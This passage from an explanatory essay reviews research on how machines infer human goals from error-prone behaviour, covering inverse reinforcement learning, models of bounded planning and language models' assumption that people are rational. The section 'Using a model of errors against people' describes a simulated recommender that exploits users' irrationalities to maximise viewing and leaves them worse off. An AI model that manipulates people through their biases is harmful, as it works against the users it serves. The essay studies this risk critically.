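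Both men's arguments also assume that a reward function exists. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) challenges the idea that human behaviour is well described as approximately maximising one. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) argues that human values have a rational structure, so a machine could infer some values from other values as well as from behaviour. That could help it reject the explanation that a player wants exactly the moves he makes, because such goals are just a list of moves. But the machine would still have to assume that people's values have a rational structure.

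Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, explains the practical difficulty in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. In his "easy" version, a machine has unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any series of observations, and must find any reasonable approximation of what that person wants. He considers even this problem wide open. Better prediction doesn't solve it, because a perfect model of Lee would play exactly as Lee does and lose the same games. To help him win, a machine must separate out the moves to discard, and for that it needs a model of his errors, which Christiano calls "the main affair".

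He thinks simple error models have been good enough in narrow domains, where people act more or less rationally, but probably won't be good enough for designing a city or running a company. Go is a narrow domain with an agreed way to win, so working out what Lee wanted is among the easier cases.

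## Programs that infer goals from people who fail: the experiments

In most experiments, the designers supply the model of human error, Christiano's "main affair". An early example is *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015), which dealt with people who lack information and people who don't stick to their own plans. A diner might walk to a restaurant without knowing that it has closed, or set out for a salad and stop for a doughnut on the way.

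*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (2020) traces errors to the difficulty of planning. It models a person who plans a few steps, acts, and plans again. Its program keeps several guesses about the person's goal and current plan, and extends the guessed plans only when the person does something new. This lets it infer a goal from someone who doubles back or makes a mistake that puts the goal permanently out of reach.

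Designers could also have the program learn what errors people make instead of specifying them in advance. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) tried this with a planner built into a neural network, so that training could adjust it. Learning the planner could give better results than assuming the wrong kind of error. But the adjustable planner only approximated an exact one, and the approximation reduced accuracy by far more than learning improved it. The researchers concluded that programs will need some built-in knowledge of human biases for the foreseeable future. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem is a reason to expect this even with a better planner.

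### How far chess players search

The closest counterpart to Lee's case comes from chess. In *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023) replaced random noise with a limit on how long a person searches before acting. Their program calculates how probable the person's moves are under each possible limit. It doesn't need a separate search for each one, because a long search passes through all the shorter ones.

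They illustrate the idea with an agent in a maze that prefers an orange star to a blue one. When the route to the orange star becomes harder to find, but not longer, the agent goes to the blue star. No reward function makes all of its routes optimal. Noisy rationality can't explain the change either, because the orange star is worth as much as before and is no farther away. A limit on the agent's search does explain it, and a machine with a model of that limit could help by giving a hint at the first turning, which is the kind of help Lee could have used.

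Jacob and colleagues then tested the method on simulated agents in mazes with five exits. The agents searched 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps ahead, and the program had to infer both their search depths and how much they valued each exit. It recovered the depths almost perfectly, while a noisy-rationality model found no significant difference between the agents.

The goals were harder to infer. The program predicted 44 per cent of the agents' next moves, compared with 20 per cent for noisy rationality, and Jacob and colleagues attributed all its remaining errors to wrong estimates of what the exits were worth. Picking one of the four directions at random would be right 25 per cent of the time, so the 20 per cent is a suspiciously weak baseline. The test also favoured the new method, because the method interpreted the agents' moves using the same formula that had generated them.

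For chess, Jacob and colleagues assumed that every player wants to win, so their program estimates only how much players search, not what their goal is. They trained a neural network on about 6 million moves from the website Lichess to predict people's moves and evaluate positions. They then added a tree search of the kind AlphaGo used and fitted the number of positions it examines separately for groups of players, using a smaller set of about 75,000 moves.

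| Model of the player | Moves predicted |
|---|---|
| Neural network alone, no search | 42.06% |
| Same amount of search for everyone | 43.64% |
| Fitted reliance on the network's first choices, by player rating | 43.77% |
| Fitted amount of search, by player rating | 44.17% |

The lead of 0.4 percentage points over the closest rival amounts to about 48 of the 12,040 test moves. The program's estimates of how much players searched are better evidence. They rose with the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time available, although the program fitted each group separately and the method did not require this pattern.

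Applied to Lee, this method would assume that he wanted to win and estimate how far ahead he read. To test that assumption, someone would have to repeat the calculation for a player who wants to lose and compare the results, as in the worked example. The method could also miss a professional's error if all strong players share it, because the network learns to evaluate positions from human games and could absorb the same misjudgement.

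### Inferring goals and foresight from real people

Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, used human data to infer at once what people valued and how far ahead they looked. In one game, 52 people had 30 seconds to cross a simulated road. In another, 47 people overtook cars on a simulated motorway. The program first learns a single reward function and several policies, each of which adds up that reward over a different number of steps. It then learns which mixture of these policies best matches what people did in each situation. Citing Armstrong and Mindermann, Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they have to assume something about how people plan, and they assume that a person's reward function stays the same however far ahead the person looks.

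The standard method, which assumes that people add up rewards over the whole future, predicted 54.9 per cent of actions on the road and 62.9 per cent on the motorway. The new program predicted 64.7 and 71.8 per cent. Kim and colleagues also divided the road game into ten kinds of situation, according to the part of the road and the closeness of the cars. The reward function that the new program learned gave a higher reward to walking forward than to standing still in all ten, though the participants more often stood still in six of them. A program that read preferences off actions would have concluded that they wanted to stand still in those six.

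But the standard method also got this right. Its reward functions had an average correlation with the new ones of about 0.75 on the road and 0.86 on the motorway, nearly as high as the correlation between two training runs of the new program. The better model of foresight improved the predictions considerably but changed the inferred goals only slightly. A program that just imitated people, with no reward function, predicted better than either method, at 68.9 and 79.4 per cent. Accurate prediction is therefore weak evidence that a program has found the right goal, as we would expect from Christiano's argument.

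The estimates of foresight are also unreliable. More anxious people varied their planning depth less (a correlation of −0.295), but the correlation weakened to −0.225 and was no longer statistically significant once the analysis controlled for their game scores. On the motorway, the estimated change in depth near another car was barely consistent across training runs.

### What language models assume about people

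Language models learn their assumptions about human error in training rather than from an explicit theory. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) examined these assumptions in *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are*. They used 9,831 problems in which people had chosen between two gambles, such as a certain $5 or an even chance of $10. They counted the gamble with the higher expected value, or average payoff, as the rational choice. People's choices had a correlation of 0.48 with the rational choices. When OpenAI's GPT-4o reasoned step by step about what a person would choose, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with the rational choices but only 0.61 with people's actual choices. Its predictions were closer to the human data when it was asked what monkeys would choose.

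The overestimate was larger in stronger models. The correlation with expected value was 0.57 for the smaller of two Llama 3 models and 0.80 for the larger.

A second experiment tested the reverse inference, from choices to preferences. The models compared 47 choices between bundles of sweets and judged which ones showed a stronger liking for a particular sweet. Someone who takes that sweet over two others shows a much stronger liking for it than someone who takes it when nothing else is on offer. GPT-4o's ranking of the choices had a correlation of 0.97 with people's ranking. Both rankings were close to what Bayes' rule gives for a noisily rational chooser. People also tend to treat each other as rational when they interpret choices, so a language model that does the same will seem to understand them.

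Language models clearly overestimate how well people choose, but Liu and colleagues didn't properly test whether the models make the mistake Russell warned of. Picking a sweet takes almost no calculation, so assuming rationality does little harm there. Human spectators make the same assumption about sweets and still don't think Lee wanted to lose. A proper test would show a model someone failing at a problem that was too hard for them and ask what they had been trying to do.

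They ran their tests of inferred preferences in the spring of 2024. Later work on other tasks suggests a similar conclusion. In *Strategizing with AI*, Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues (2025) studied a game in which everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to a fraction of the average, say two thirds, wins. If all the players reason perfectly, and know that the others do, they all pick 0. Real players don't all pick 0, so picking it usually loses. The Brighter Side of News' *AI models tested in a classic economics game reveal major differences* lists five models in the study, including Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. According to HSE University's *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists*, the models often lost because they played as if people were more logical than they were.

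The newest models choose very consistently. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), GPT-5.2 took a gamble in 99 per cent of trials where the gamble was worth more than the certain alternative, and in under 3 per cent where it was worth less. A model that chooses this way could still predict that people won't. But *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) found systematic differences between language models' risky choices and people's, and advises caution about using the models as stand-ins for people.

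*"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* (2026) found a "superhuman bias" in language models that role-play as school pupils. Telling the model to act like a child didn't remove the bias. Adding an explicit limit on working memory brought the answers closer to those of real pupils, so here too the improvement came from a model of error that the designers supplied.

### What a wrong model costs

Every model of human choice is misspecified to some degree, meaning that it differs from how people really choose. If slight differences could ruin the inferred goal, improving the models would be of little use. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved that slight differences can ruin it in the worst case. Their result holds for any problem with a continuous range of actions, any assumed model and any set of observations. There is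 always a possible person whose behaviour differs from the model by an arbitrarily small amount and makes the observed actions the most likely ones, but whose reward function the program infers with a large error. The squared error is more than half the largest that the range of possible reward functions allows.

The proof works by changing the person's behaviour at exactly the actions in the data, which real people have no reason to do. Hong and colleagues therefore looked for a condition that rules such cases out. Let θ be the numbers that define the true reward function, and θ̂ the ones the program infers by choosing whichever make the observed behaviour most likely under its model. Under their condition,

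E‖θ̂ − θ‖² ≤ (2/c) × D

The left side is the expected squared error in the inferred numbers. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. Here it compares the person's real action probabilities with the model's, averaged over the situations the person actually meets. Improving the model enough to halve D also halves the limit on the error.

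The constant c comes from the condition, called strong log-concavity. Roughly, if raising a reward has made an action less likely, raising it further must not make the action likely again. Hong and colleagues show that even a simple navigation problem can break this rule. They also assume that exactly one reward function fits the data best, so their result does not address the ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann proved.

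D is an average over positions, which helps to explain the worked example. For the shallow reader who wants to win, the noisy model's divergence is 0 in the easy positions and about 1.5 in the traps. The noisy model inferred the right goal from all 100 positions, where the divergence averages 0.3, but the wrong one from the traps alone, where it averages 1.5. The theorem doesn't strictly cover a choice between just two goals, but the example follows the same pattern.

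Hong and colleagues also studied failures by real people. Ten people played Lunar Lander, a game about steering a spacecraft onto a landing pad. They tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The program had to infer the pad's position from behaviour like theirs. Its error shrank as its model of the pilot moved from near-perfect play towards a copy of the ten people's play. The result shows that a better model helps, but not how to get one, since the copy was based on the people's own play. The program also considered only where the pad might be, so it never had to rule out that the pilot wanted to crash.

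With the right model of a person, a program can even use their errors to infer what they want. *Human irrationality* describes a person who stands near a hole with two rewards beyond it. A rational person backs away whichever reward they prefer, so their choice doesn't show their preference, but an over-optimistic person heads for the one they want.

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, which Russell co-wrote, reaches a related result for people who are still learning. An observer who knows only that a person's average loss from mistakes shrinks towards zero can learn which action is best for that person, but can't in general learn how much better it is. If the person's choices settle into noisy rationality, the observer can work out how much better one action is than another by counting how often the person takes each.

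Even with the noisy formula, an observer can't tell whether an unlikely choice was a mistake. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare IRL with a branch of economics that uses the same formula to infer preferences. Those economists assume that the person sees things the observer doesn't, so an unlikely choice may have been the best one. Under that assumption, a strange move by Lee would mean that he had noticed something in the position. The formula fits his moves equally well whether he had noticed something or made a mistake, but the difference matters if a machine is about to correct him.

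IRL is still useful where people mostly know what they are doing. Rawat and Rust give the example of Google Maps, which learned drivers' preferences from 110 million trips and improved its recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent.

### Using a model of errors against people

A machine that had learned which positions Lee misreads could warn him about them or steer him into them. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, argue that it is more dangerous for a machine to learn people's irrationalities than their values. To achieve its own goal, a machine that has learned only people's values has to offer them some of what they want, whereas one that has learned only their irrationalities can exploit those instead.

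They simulated a system that recommends one video a day out of 1,000 and succeeds if the user watches it to the end. Each video has five features that appeal to the user's preferences and five, such as cliffhangers, that exploit the user's irrationalities. Both sets count equally towards the chance that the user finishes the video, but only a match with the preferences benefits the user. A video with a value of zero is worth as much to the user as doing something else.

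| Recommender | Videos watched to the end | Average value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Knows preferences and irrationalities, maximises viewing | about 77% | about −2.4 |
| Chooses the video the user would most enjoy | about 46% | about +3 |

A system that started out knowing only the user's irrationalities did the most harm at first, and one that started out knowing only the user's preferences did the least. As both systems learned more about the user, their results moved towards the figures in the first row.

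The harm to users in the simulation depends on Gorman and Armstrong's assumption that exploiting an irrationality has no value for the user. The comparison also suggests that the goal of maximising viewing causes much of the harm. A recommender designed to help users enjoy themselves could learn all about cliffhangers and not use them. Gorman and Armstrong's worry is more convincing for a machine whose goals are still unfinished, because it may learn how to manipulate people before it has learned what they want.

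They conclude that machines should learn values directly rather than infer them from behaviour and biases. This would avoid the danger, but it is hard to combine with Russell's proposal, which needs a model of errors to learn preferences from behaviour.

### Whether people maximise preferences at all

The programs in all these experiments infer a reward function from behaviour. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* argues that this is the wrong thing to infer. A ranking of outcomes leaves out people's reasons for valuing them, and some values may not be comparable on a single scale. The paper proposes that AI systems should instead follow standards that the people affected have agreed on and that suit the system's social role, such as that of an assistant.

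The match in Seoul illustrates this view well. Even if AlphaGo had correctly inferred that Lee wanted to win, nobody thinks it should have let him, because an opponent is supposed to try to beat you. A Go teacher who knew the same thing about Lee's wishes ought to show him the winning move.

A defender of preferences can reply that Lee wanted to win a fair contest, so being given the win would not have satisfied him. That is surely true, and it explains why the opponent and the teacher should act differently. But it means his preference depends on how he wins as well as on the result, and a machine could not have learned that from his moves alone, because he would have played the same moves if he had cared only about the result.
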